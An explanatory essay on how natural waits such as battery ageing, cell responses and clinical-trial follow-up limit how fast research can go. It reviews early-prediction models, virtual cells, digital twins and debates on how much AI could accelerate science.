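The method probably works because the graphite electrode in these cells has room for more lithium than the cell contains. When some of the graphite stops working, the rest can still hold all the lithium, so capacity does not fall. But the remaining graphite has to fill up further, which shifts the voltages at which lithium enters and leaves, so the damage is visible in the voltage curve before it affects capacity. Eventually there is too little room, lithium starts to plate, and capacity drops quickly.

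To check this, the team cycled more cells at three charging speeds, adding occasional very slow cycles that make such shifts easier to see. The shifts were consistent with a loss of both graphite and lithium, and they grew with charging speed. But the change in the energy a cell delivered during slow cycles was only 53% to 66% of the change during fast ones, so some of the signal comes from effects that appear at high current, which the team had not yet identified.

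### Shorter tests and fewer tests

A year later, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, used early prediction to search for the best way to charge the same model of cell to 80% in ten minutes. They had 224 candidate protocols, each a different sequence of currents, and a machine that could cycle 48 cells at once. The team finished in 16 days, whereas testing every protocol on three cells until they wore out would have taken about 560 days (672 tests in 14 batches of about 40 days each).

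Most of the saving came from shorter tests. Stopping each cell at 100 cycles cut a batch from 40 days to four, which would have cut the 560 days to 56. Choosing the tests automatically cut the number of cells from 672 to 192, or four batches, and the 56 days to 16. This further 3.5-fold reduction is relative to a plan to test every protocol three times. With early prediction, testing each protocol once would have taken five batches, or 20 days.

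The automatic choice mattered more for where the repeats went. After each batch, a program estimated every protocol's average cycle life, μ, and the uncertainty in that estimate, σ, partly from the results of similar protocols. It then picked the 48 protocols with the highest values of

μ + βσ

A larger β makes the program more likely to choose protocols it has little data on over those that already look good. The program lowered β after every batch. It used two-thirds of the cells on a fifth of the 224 protocols and never tried 117 of them.

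To validate the result, Attia and colleagues ran five cells on each of nine protocols until they wore out. The program's ranking of the nine matched the measured ranking well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cells on the three protocols it ranked highest lasted 895 cycles on average, against 728 for four protocols adapted from earlier research. Those three used nearly constant current, whereas most published advice was to lower the current as the cell charges. The predicted lifetimes were generally too long, probably because these cells had spent longer in storage than the cells used to train the predictor.

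The 16 days do not include the time already spent running 41 cells to the end of their lives to train the predictor, or the time spent running another 45 to check it. *Feature-driven closed-loop optimization for battery fast charging* (2023) avoids building a predictor by searching for charging protocols that improve an early measurement. But researchers know which measurement to improve only because earlier cells were run to the end of their lives.

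Using a program to choose what to test helps most when there are too many candidates to test even briefly. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering used a program that started from 58 measurements to search a million possible electrolyte ingredients, and they tested the candidates it selected in real batteries during the search. They found four that rivalled the best available, though each experiment still took weeks or months.

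### Predicting new designs from old cells

Both of those battery studies used one model of cell, but a manufacturer wants to know how long a cell of a new design will last. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried to predict this from old public data. They collected records of 200 small cylindrical cells, used some of them only to tune the method, and tested the predictions on 123 large flat cells from the manufacturer Farasis. The large cells had 20 to 75 times the capacity of the small ones and came in eight types, some with silicon in the negative electrode. Farasis also funded the work, which later appeared in *Nature*, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026).

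The method, which the team calls discovery learning, first chooses which cells to build and cycle 50 times. It then fits a physical model to the early cycles to estimate 14 properties of each cell, such as how quickly lithium moves through each electrode. A predictor trained on the old cells estimates cycle life from these properties. Finally, the method uses those predictions to estimate cycle life under untested conditions. This last step relies only on temperature and current, so it can extend results for a known design but cannot predict cycle life for a new design before any cells of that design have been built.

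The 123 cells formed 37 groups, each with one design and one set of test conditions. Using tests on 63 cells from 26 of the groups, the method predicted the average life of all 37 groups with an error of 7.2%. The average error was almost the same for the 11 untested groups, but a measure that gives large errors more weight was 142 cycles for those groups, against 56 for the 26 tested groups.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would take 33 days instead of 1,333. They assume a machine that holds only eight cells, so the full tests need 16 rounds of 83 days, and the short ones need eight rounds of about four days. With enough machines to run every cell at once, the full tests would take 83 days. Most of the 1,333 days therefore come from a shortage of machines. The short tests cut the wait that would remain even with enough machines from 83 days to about four.

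*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), published in a journal in September 2026, presents the broadest predictor so far. The model uses voltage and current from up to the first 100 cycles and a written description of the cell and the test. A general version was trained on 13 lithium-ion datasets and then adapted to each one.

| Predictor | Cells it learned from | Cells in the test | Early cycles | Average error |
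|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues | 41 of one model | 83 of the same model | 100 | 9.1% |
| Discovery learning | Public data on small cylindrical cells | 123 large flat cells, 63 of them cycled | 50 | 7.2% |
| Pretrained battery transformer, general | About 490 from 13 datasets | About 160 from the same datasets | Up to 100 | 15.1% |
| Pretrained battery transformer, adapted | The same, with extra training on each dataset | Held-back cells from 12 datasets | Up to 100 | 13.7% |

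The methods can't be ranked by their errors, because the tests differed in difficulty. The transformer was tested on many more kinds of cell. Discovery learning predicted group averages, which are easier to predict than values for single cells, and it counted a cell as worn out at 90% of its initial capacity instead of 80%.

All of these predictors have little training data. The transformer's full collection has 977 cells in 532 combinations of design and test conditions, and 418 of them have only one cell. *Cycle Life Prediction for Lithium-ion Batteries* (2024) warns that the shortage can make predictors look more accurate than they are, because researchers often have to use data that do not suit their question, and information about the test cells can leak into the training.

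Predicting battery life is even harder for a new chemistry. The general version of the transformer made large errors when applied directly to sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial lithium-ion cells. After further training on a limited number of cells of each kind whose full lifetimes were known, its errors were 19% to 42% smaller than those of the best competing model. Discovery learning needed no full-lifetime data for its new designs, but they were all lithium-ion cells, which its physical model already described.

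### Driving and storage

A perfect prediction of how long a cell lasts in a laboratory test can still be wrong about how long it lasts in a car. Most tests discharge the cell at a constant rate, whereas a driver accelerates, brakes and parks. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* compared constant discharge with realistic driving patterns at the same average current, and found that the driving patterns gave up to 38% more full cycles. The experiment used 92 cells and took more than two years, according to *Existing EV batteries may last up to 40% longer than previously estimated*.

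Some of the capacity loss in constant-load tests is also temporary. In *Apparent vs. true battery aging*, Schreiber, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that constant loads aged cells more than real driving did, and that cells recovered up to 52% of their lost capacity after 15 months of rest. A predictor trained on constant-load tests would count that temporary loss as ageing.

Storage is a bigger problem, because a cycling test leaves most of it out. A car with a range of 400 kilometres that covers 15,000 a year uses about 38 full cycles a year, so 1,000 cycles would take almost 27 years. A laboratory can run those cycles in 83 days, which leaves the cell hardly any time to age at rest. Alexis Geslin, who co-wrote the driving study, says in Technology Networks' *Real-World Data Shows EV Batteries Outperform Lab Predictions* that time ages the battery more than cycling does in private cars that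 mostly stand parked.

Testers can speed up storage ageing with heat and use the Arrhenius law, as in creep tests, to convert the results to normal temperatures, but they have few long records to check the conversion against. Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *A decade of insights*, which followed commercial cells for 13 years. They tested how well the law explains the effect of temperature and found that capacity loss grew with a range of powers of time. The power strongly affects a forecast. A cell that loses 2% in its first year will have lost about 7% after 13 years if the loss grows with the square root of time, but 26% if it grows in proportion to time.

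Testers also can't safely measure the two kinds of ageing separately and add them up. *Coupled influence of state-of-charge and storage temperature on calendar aging* (2025) treats them as linked, and reports that cells stored at 55 °C lost more capacity and more usable lithium if they were highly charged. Two cells with the same number of cycles could therefore age quite differently, depending on their charge and temperature during storage.

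### Sudden late failure

Some cells lose capacity slowly for most of their lives and then rapidly, producing a bend in the capacity curve that engineers call a knee. Attia, Bills and colleagues list six ways a knee can arise, including plating and the depletion of an electrolyte additive that protects the cell. Before the knee, two cells with equal capacity may have very different remaining lifetimes. Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, found correlations of up to 0.84 between measures of the knee and the end of life. But waiting for the knee would use up much of the time that early prediction is meant to save.

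The 2019 method could predict a knee because the loss of graphite left a trace in the voltage curve. Attia, Bills and colleagues warn that some other causes of a knee involve internal changes that electrical measurements cannot detect. In those cases, neither data from more early cycles nor better analysis would help. Stopping full tests at 90% of capacity also leaves a gap in the training data, because the tests would miss a plunge that begins at 85%.

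A new kind of cell may also fail in a way that older cells did not. Most of the small cells in the discovery-learning data lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, whereas most of the Farasis cells eventually lost it faster. The predictions were still accurate, but the team could confirm this only because Farasis had run full life tests on its cells. A manufacturer can start such tests on a few cells of each new kind on the first day, and use early predictions to compare variations on the design while the tests run.

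## Computer models of cells and patients

Models that predict battery life need records of batteries already run to the end of their lives. A simulation of a living cell built from the laws of physics could in principle calculate what the cell will do without any record of a cell doing it. But for most of the biological processes that researchers have to wait for, such a simulation runs far slower than the cell.

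### Simulating atoms one step at a time

Molecular dynamics programs calculate the force on every atom, move each atom a tiny distance, and repeat. Each time step has to be much shorter than one cycle of the molecule's fastest vibration, or the errors grow until the simulated molecule flies apart. Bonds to hydrogen vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Even when programmers hold those bonds at a fixed length, the usual step is only about two femtoseconds.

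One millisecond of simulated time therefore takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. The 20 minutes in which *E. coli* can divide would take 6 × 10¹⁷, and the day a human cell needs to divide would take about 4 × 10¹⁹. At a million steps a second, roughly what the fastest purpose-built machines manage for a single protein in water, the millisecond takes almost six days and the 20 minutes would take 19,000 years. This is half a billion times slower than real time, and the simulation covers one protein, not a whole cell. Extra processors allow more atoms, but they cannot compute later steps in advance, because each step starts from the positions that the previous one produced.

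Trained models avoid the steps altogether. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids without following the protein as it folds. According to the news site Transformer, it could do so because generations of biologists had already taken pictures of real proteins and stored the results in a public data bank. Isolating and imaging a handful of proteins could take a doctoral student years. Very little of that time was spent waiting for proteins to fold, since many small ones do so in under a second. AlphaFold saved an enormous amount of laboratory work, but it did not speed up the biological processes themselves.

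### Virtual cells

Researchers hope virtual cell models will do for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins. Given the gene activity of an undisturbed cell and a proposed change, such as a drug or an edit that turns one gene down, the model predicts the resulting gene activity. Most of the training data on gene edits come from Perturb-seq. In this method, researchers use the gene-editing system CRISPR to turn different genes up or down in different cells, wait several days for the cells to respond, and then measure the RNA in each one.

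A perfect virtual cell would save those days and the laboratory work around them. The larger benefit would be the number of experiments it could cover, since people have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and hundreds of cell types. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, adds that some cells are difficult or impossible to test directly, including rare types and those that do not multiply outside the body.

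In 2025 several teams found that these models did no better than very simple rules. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven of them. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rule they had to beat was

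y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

Here y is the logarithm of each gene's activity. The rule adds the two separate effects, which assumes that the genes never interact. Every model had a substantially larger error than this rule. The models were also no better at finding real interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline gets some interactions right because, when two genes interact, their combined effect is usually weaker than the sum of their separate effects.

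For single genes that the models had not seen altered, an even simpler rule was to predict the average of all the altered cells in the training data. None of the models beat it consistently. *Systema* found similar results with three established models on ten datasets, as did a Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025).

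Some researchers blame the scoring. Different gene edits often cause similar changes, so a model can score well by always predicting the average change, which doesn't help a biologist decide which gene to target. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common measures reward this behaviour and proposes others that do not. *VCBench* (2026), which compares nine models, notes that measures focused on what is distinctive about each change can reveal strengths of deep learning that the usual measures miss. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the matter unsettled. The objection is fair and explains why the average is hard to beat on certain scores, but it does not show that the models were useful.

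Arc Institute has run two public contests. For the first, in 2025, it turned down one of 300 genes in each of about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells and measured the results. It released part of the data and asked teams to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models improved at telling one gene's effect from another's, but almost all did worse than the baseline on average error per gene. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

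The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effect of turning down 300 genes in three kinds of cell for which the organisers had given them data only from undisturbed cells. The Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, ahead of 0.3348 for a team of two independent researchers and 0.3263 for the company Xaira. The score combines six measures, so 0.44 does not mean 44% correct. The top five teams all started with real measurements of the same genes in other cells and adjusted them. Public data from one line of leukaemia cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The winning model predicted far too many changes. In the practice-round cells, turning down a gene significantly changed 22 to 44 others, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500.

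The best result so far is in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, published on 1 December 2026. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained CellGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, on 564 million single-cell profiles. They trained it to predict how each response differs from the average response, so it gains nothing by repeating the average. Repeats of a real experiment do not match exactly, which limits how well any prediction can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

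| What the model had to predict | CellGemma's correlation with the measured change | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Two genes altered together, each already seen | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| A new drug, in a large screen of cancer cells | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| A new gene, in the stem cells of the 2025 contest | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Clinical samples, within a study | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clinical samples, in a different study | 0.28 | 0.05 |

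CellGemma is clearly better than the average response, but its accuracy falls by nearly half when it applies what it learned from one clinical study to another. The stem cells remain difficult for all the models. *OCCAM* (2026) tested another new model alongside four older ones, and in those cells all five had at least ten times the error of a baseline that simply predicted the activity of undisturbed cells.

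Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for new ways to make thyroid cancer cells more vulnerable to CAR T cells. These are immune cells engineered to attack any cell carrying a chosen surface protein, and they fail when a tumour carries too little of it. The team used the model to screen every gene and 15,000 compounds for ways to make the cancer cells display more of one such protein, GPNMB. They then ran laboratory tests on candidates that had not been in the model's data. Some compounds raised GPNMB and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

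This success saved mostly work rather than time. With enough dishes and money, a laboratory could test 15,000 compounds side by side in the same few days, because that is how long the cells take to respond. The shortlisted compounds still needed those days. Virtual screening shortens research most when each round of tests depends on the last, because a model that correctly predicts the first round lets the laboratory start with the second.

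### Digital twins in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, a digital twin is a forecast of how a particular participant would have fared without the new treatment. A model trained on data from the control groups of earlier trials makes the forecast from the participant's measurements on the first day.

Statisticians use the twins to remove some of the noise. Patients with the same disease decline at different speeds, and that variation hides the effect of the drug. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with what happens, subtracting the predictable part leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance. Suppose a trial would normally have n people in each group and its planners keep all n in the treated group. The control group can then shrink to m, where

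(1 − r²)(1/n + 1/m) = 2/n

which gives

m = n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

Researchers tried this on AWARE, AbbVie's 96-week trial of an antibody against early Alzheimer's disease. The twins' forecasts correlated at 0.30 to 0.39 with the changes in patients' scores at the end of the trial. By the formula, a similar trial could reach the same precision with 17% to 26% fewer control patients, and the researchers reported the same reduction.

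The trial would still last 96 weeks. A twin supplies an estimate of what an untreated patient would score at week 96, but measuring the drug's effect at that point requires treated patients who have reached it. Even with a perfect correlation (r = 1), where the formula gives a control group of zero, the treated patients still have to take the drug for 96 weeks. The twins do shorten recruitment. If a trial needs 300 people in each group and its clinics enrol 20 a month, 26% fewer controls means 78 fewer people and about four months less recruiting.

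Removing the control group altogether would also be risky. As long as some patients are randomly assigned a placebo, an inaccurate twin only makes the trial less precise. Without those patients, any error in the forecast becomes an error in the estimated effect of the drug. If the twins predicted faster decline than patients now have, perhaps because general care had improved since the earlier trials, a useless drug would appear to work.

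### Forecasting disease from health records

Other models forecast a person's future illnesses. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Delphi-2M, trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. It works much like a language model, but its "words" are diagnoses, each paired with the person's age at the time. Its inputs also include sex, weight, smoking and drinking.

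Delphi-2M uses a person's history to estimate a hazard rate λᵢ for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases, and treats these rates as constant until the next event. If the rates add up to Λ, the average time to the next event is 1/Λ, and the chance that the event is disease i is λᵢ/Λ. For someone with a total rate of 0.2 a year and a heart attack rate of 0.02 a year, the next event comes after five years on average and has a 10% chance of being a heart attack. The program draws an event and its date at random from these rates, adds them to the history, and repeats the process to produce a complete imaginary life in moments.

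When two people were the same age and sex and only one went on to develop a disease, Delphi-2M gave that person the higher risk about 76% of the time on average, and 70% when forecasting ten years ahead. Guessing would be right half the time. The team also tested the model, without retraining, on the records of 1.9 million Danes. It roughly matched the risk scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood test.

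Shmatko and colleagues also gave the model people's histories up to the age of 60 and let it simulate the rest. The simulated rates of disease at 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, but the model was much less accurate for individuals. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% were after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. A health service could use forecasts like these to plan for the number of patients it will have in 2040, but they are little help in predicting which diagnoses a particular person will have by then.

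Forecasting who will fall ill is also different from forecasting what a treatment will do. Suppose a drug cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack by a fifth, and doctors give it to people whose risk is 20% but not to people whose risk is 5%. In the records, 16% of those taking the drug have heart attacks, against 5% of the rest. A model trained on these records could predict both rates correctly and still associate the drug with about three times the risk. Analysts can correct for this if the records include everything that led doctors to prescribe the drug, but they often don't. Delphi-2M does not take medicines as an input. Its forecasts reflect the care people received when the records were made, and changing one entry in a patient's history does not show what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment.

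### Waits that other people have already served

Delphi-2M can forecast ten years ahead in moments because the volunteers whose data trained it had already lived through those years. The Danish records go back to 1978. Finished trials are valuable for the same reason, and researchers now measure ageing clocks in blood stored from them.

No patient records exist for a treatment that nobody has taken, and the records for a recent treatment are too short to show its delayed effects. If a model had been trained in 1950 on every medical record in the world, its data would have included hardly any of the vaginal cancers that DES later caused, because the daughters of the women who took it were still children.

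New records of slow outcomes are also hard to produce. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, points out in Transformer that measuring primate lifespans at scale is impractical. But a company with enough money can run thousands of cell experiments at once, so training data are growing fastest for outcomes that appear within days.

Even for single cells, the data mostly don't track change over time. Reading a cell's RNA kills the cell, so each profile captures only one moment, and researchers have to infer change by comparing different cells. McCarty argues that a virtual cell will need much better measurements of how cells change over time. He adds that biologists often cannot predict even whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

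### Whether fast experiments can teach slow biology

A model could predict an outcome absent from its training data if it has learned the mechanisms that produce it. Astronomers can predict future eclipses because the laws of motion do not change. Likewise, if a drug's effect on a disease is the sum of many quick events inside cells, enough quick experiments might make it possible to predict the slow result.

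There is some evidence that training a model on one experiment helps it predict the results of another. The most accurate method in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison was a simple linear model first trained on gene edits in a different cell line. Its predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped much less, which suggests that data on how cells respond to changes are more useful than a large amount of data on cells at rest. CellGemma's thyroid cancer results are stronger evidence because they came from new laboratory tests of changes absent from its data.

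The 2026 contest also showed the limits of this transfer. When the organisers compared a gene's effects in different kinds of cell, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten leading models in the practice round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, according to DeepTech深科技. The models captured what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each kind different. A drug's side effects often depend on those differences, because a drug that helps one tissue may harm another. David Burke, an adviser to Arc Institute, said at the award ceremony that models do not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

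In all of these tests, the model also learns from cells a few days after a change and predicts other cells at about the same point. None of the tests checks whether a model can use data from those first days to predict what happens over decades, as tissues scar, immune systems adapt and damaged cells accumulate. A cell model trained only on the first week could miss these late changes, just as short creep tests on steel missed late changes in the metal.

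Researchers could test the reply without waiting for a new trial. They could train a model on fast experiments alone and use it to predict the results of long trials that have already finished, including those in which a promising drug did harm. Torcetrapib would be a good case, since it improved patients' cholesterol but raised their death rate. Keeping the results out of the training data would be difficult, because if a model learned from the medical literature, its training data probably included torcetrapib's results. The fairest tests would therefore use trials that report after the model's training ends, but there are few of these in any one year.

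## How much natural waits would slow research done by AI

Computer models cannot yet predict most outcomes that take a long time to appear, so an AI system that did all the thinking in a research project would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. People who expect AI to do most research disagree about how much these waits would slow progress.

The best-known estimate comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out. Amodei predicts that such a system could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

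He expects so much because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on long searching, and many could have come earlier. Biologists learned of the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Bacteria grow overnight, so natural waits can explain little of that delay.

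Amodei's reason for not expecting more is that experiments take a certain time, and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. But many discoveries do not depend on one another, so teams could work on them side by side. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same rate. Running more projects at once increases what a decade can produce, but experiments that take more than a year still cannot finish in the first year.

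*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, with the largest speedups in mathematics and computer science. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments.

### Waits, rounds and total time

A simple model shows what a natural wait does to a faster project:

total time = W + R/s

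W is the time spent on natural waits, R is the time spent on everything else, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. For a project that now lasts ten years, three of them natural waits, W is three years and R is seven.

| What changes | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | none |
| Everything else becomes ten times as fast | 3.7 years | 2.7-fold |
| Everything else takes no time at all | 3 years | 3.3-fold |
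| Everything else becomes ten times as fast, and the waits halve | 2.2 years | 4.5-fold |

Once everything else is ten times as fast, making it infinitely fast saves only another 0.7 years. Halving the waits saves 1.5.

It also matters whether the three years are one wait or several. If a project takes n rounds, each with a wait w and other work r, the total is

total time = n(w + r/s)

Suppose the ten-year project consists of five rounds, each with about seven months of waiting and 17 months of other work. If the other work goes ten times as fast, each round takes about nine months and the project takes 3.7 years. If a better researcher could also reach the same answer in two rounds, the project would take a year and a half, with each wait as long as before. But if the three years of waiting are instead one long follow-up of patients, there are no rounds to remove.

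Researchers can also reduce the number of rounds by running more experiments in parallel. If each of the five rounds is a choice among ten options, doing the rounds in turn takes 50 experiments. Testing every combination at once takes one round but 100,000 experiments. That many experiments may be feasible with dishes of cells, but not with groups of patients. The approach also works only if researchers can list all the options before seeing any results.

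In the model, if everything except the waits became 100 times as fast, Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in ten years would hold only if that century contained no more than about nine years of natural waits that had to follow one another. Waits that run at the same time count once, so thousands of independent projects would not exceed this limit, but a chain of dependent projects could. Nine years is enough for nine successive one-year trials, but not for two successive five-year trials. The forecast is therefore plausible for tools that researchers can test in cells within days, and much less plausible for treatments that each build on the long-term results of the last.

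The model overestimates the speedup from AI in one respect, because it speeds up all the other work equally. AI could write an application to a regulator in minutes, but the regulator may still take as long to answer, and patients may still take as long to volunteer.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose website If Anyone Builds It accompanies their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But they expect these waits to limit research much less than they appear to, because thought can substitute for experiments. In the model's terms, they expect AI to reduce W and n as well as R.

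They list several ways to do this. A thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is equally reliable. It may run many less reliable tests in parallel, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and then separate the results. It may build something that does the experiments faster, such as one bacterium that makes every drug on a list, replacing many separate orders to a laboratory. It may also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is true.

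People have already tried versions of most of these to shorten a wait. Researchers who study ageing reuse old data by testing blood from finished trials, and metallurgists heat steel to get a quicker test. In nuclear safety assessments, analysts design for several outcomes by assuming that waste glass dissolves at its fastest rate throughout. With the bacterium, researchers would save time on ordering and handling, but they would still have to wait for it to grow.

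Running many unreliable tests works only for some kinds of unreliability. If each of n tests has a random error of typical size σ, and all of them share an error b, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

More tests shrink the second term but leave b unchanged. Scanning 20,000 women on sodium fluoride instead of 202 would have measured the rise in their bone density very precisely, but the result would have been just as misleading about their fractures. Finding b requires comparing the quick test with the slow outcome.

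Yudkowsky and Soares also cite historical examples, including the Human Genome Project, which read the full sequence of human DNA. It was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping was done in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that clever people can remove a bottleneck, but the bottleneck was not a natural wait. Laboratories could read many pieces of DNA at once. The biological step, growing bacteria that carried copies of the pieces, took about a day at a time, and no step required waiting for a person to age.

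Their second example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicts that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers confirmed this during a total solar eclipse in May 1919, after a wait that Yudkowsky and Soares count as eight years. Einstein published the full theory only in late 1915, so the eight years must run from his first prediction in 1911, which gave half the correct bending. He corrected the prediction by improving the theory, before anyone had measured the bending, and that correction supports their case better than the eight-year wait does.

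Astronomers did have to wait for the eclipse, but only for a chance to observe the effect. Starlight bends immediately, so other tests could have replaced the eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a civilisation with spaceflight could have checked the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites. There is no such faster test for a drug that takes two years to thicken bone.

They add that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory before the eclipse, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. This is their strongest point, but it relies on many decades of earlier observations. Astronomers needed those records to detect the oddity, because Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction by only about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree.

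Amodei gives particle physics as a counterexample. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose among them, and he doubts that superhuman intelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a larger accelerator sooner. How far thought can replace experiment therefore depends largely on whether someone has already recorded the observations needed to settle the question. Nobody has recorded how a new alloy or drug behaves after 20 years, though old records may reveal a mechanism it shares with something older.

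Even where a final test is unavoidable, careful thought can reduce the number of attempts before it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software, which engineers release half-working and then repair, with space probes, which engineers plan carefully because each launch is so expensive. An AI system that planned every slow experiment as carefully as a space probe might need two rounds where people now need five, but it would still have to wait for each round to finish.

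### Whether better drugs make trials shorter

These arguments matter most for clinical trials, which contain the longest waits in medicine and usually come last. Amodei blames much of their length on weak drugs. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life, and a small benefit takes a large study to measure. He thinks powerful AI would find drugs with larger effects, and that about one year per drug, with a few attempts, would be fast enough for his forecast. In a 2026 interview he suggested that trials of better-designed drugs might take one year.

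Teslo wrote her essay in reply to that remark, which she argues confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI might raise that share considerably. But patients' bodies still need time to respond to a drug and to develop side effects, however confident its designers are. Her main example is osteoporosis, where an excellent animal model has not shortened the fracture trials.

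She is right about a single trial of a drug with a given effect. But a higher success rate can still save time across a series of trials. At one success in ten, a company that tried drugs one after another would need ten attempts on average, and at one in two it would need two. At the one-in-ten rate, testing ten drugs at once gives a 65% chance that at least one works, if their failures are unrelated. They often are related, because companies tend to pursue the same ideas. Daphne Koller, who heads the drug company insitro, found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in development in 2024 involved just 37 biological targets.

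A larger effect also shortens some trials. Teslo mentions this only in a footnote about stopping early when a drug works overwhelmingly well. By the event formula from the vaccine trials, a trial of a drug that cuts a risk by 80% needs about 16 events, compared with 88 for a drug that halves it. Amodei's argument is sound where the outcome is an event that can happen to anyone at any time, such as an infection.

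It is weaker for diseases that get worse slowly. A drug that only halts such a disease can beat placebo by no more than the amount untreated patients decline. In a trial in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, patients on placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, so a drug that stopped the disease completely would have shown a benefit of only 20 millilitres. To show a large benefit sooner, a drug would have to restore what patients had already lost.

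Delayed effects take time to appear, however large a treatment's immediate effect is. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months, and thinks two months would arguably have been enough. But the three weeks between doses and the two months of safety follow-up that the FDA wanted add up to nearly three months, even with instant recruitment and paperwork. Approval in two months would have meant skipping part of this wait and accepting less evidence on safety, which may have been worth it in a pandemic.

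Whether a trial can fit into a year depends mostly on the disease. Trials take 16 weeks to reach their main result in psoriasis, a year in pulmonary fibrosis, and two years in osteoporosis when they measure bone density. The planned trial of metformin against diseases of old age would take six years.

These differences also influence where companies invest. In a 2015 study of US cancer research that Teslo cites, about 92% of blood cancer approvals relied on quick surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produces many good drugs while trials stay the same length, Teslo expects investment to go to diseases with quick endpoints, and ageing to lag behind.

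Much of the delay Teslo wants to cut is regulatory rather than natural. She recommends that the United States copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. People in the industry told her that such trials start about twice as fast there. She also describes a loop in which AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs, which then need more trials. Faster starts would speed up that loop, but each cycle would still include the time patients take to respond.

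Amodei thinks human lifespan could double, to about 150 years. He guesses that the most important requirement is a reliable biomarker of ageing, which would avoid the need to wait for deaths. He adds that it must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A powerful search makes this problem worse. Suppose an AI system screens a million compounds and picks the one that most lowers the reading on an ageing clock. If half of the variation in the clock's response comes from effects unrelated to ageing, and both halves follow bell curves, that compound's true benefit will on average be half of what the clock indicates. If the unrelated effects include serious harm, the search may also favour harmful compounds.

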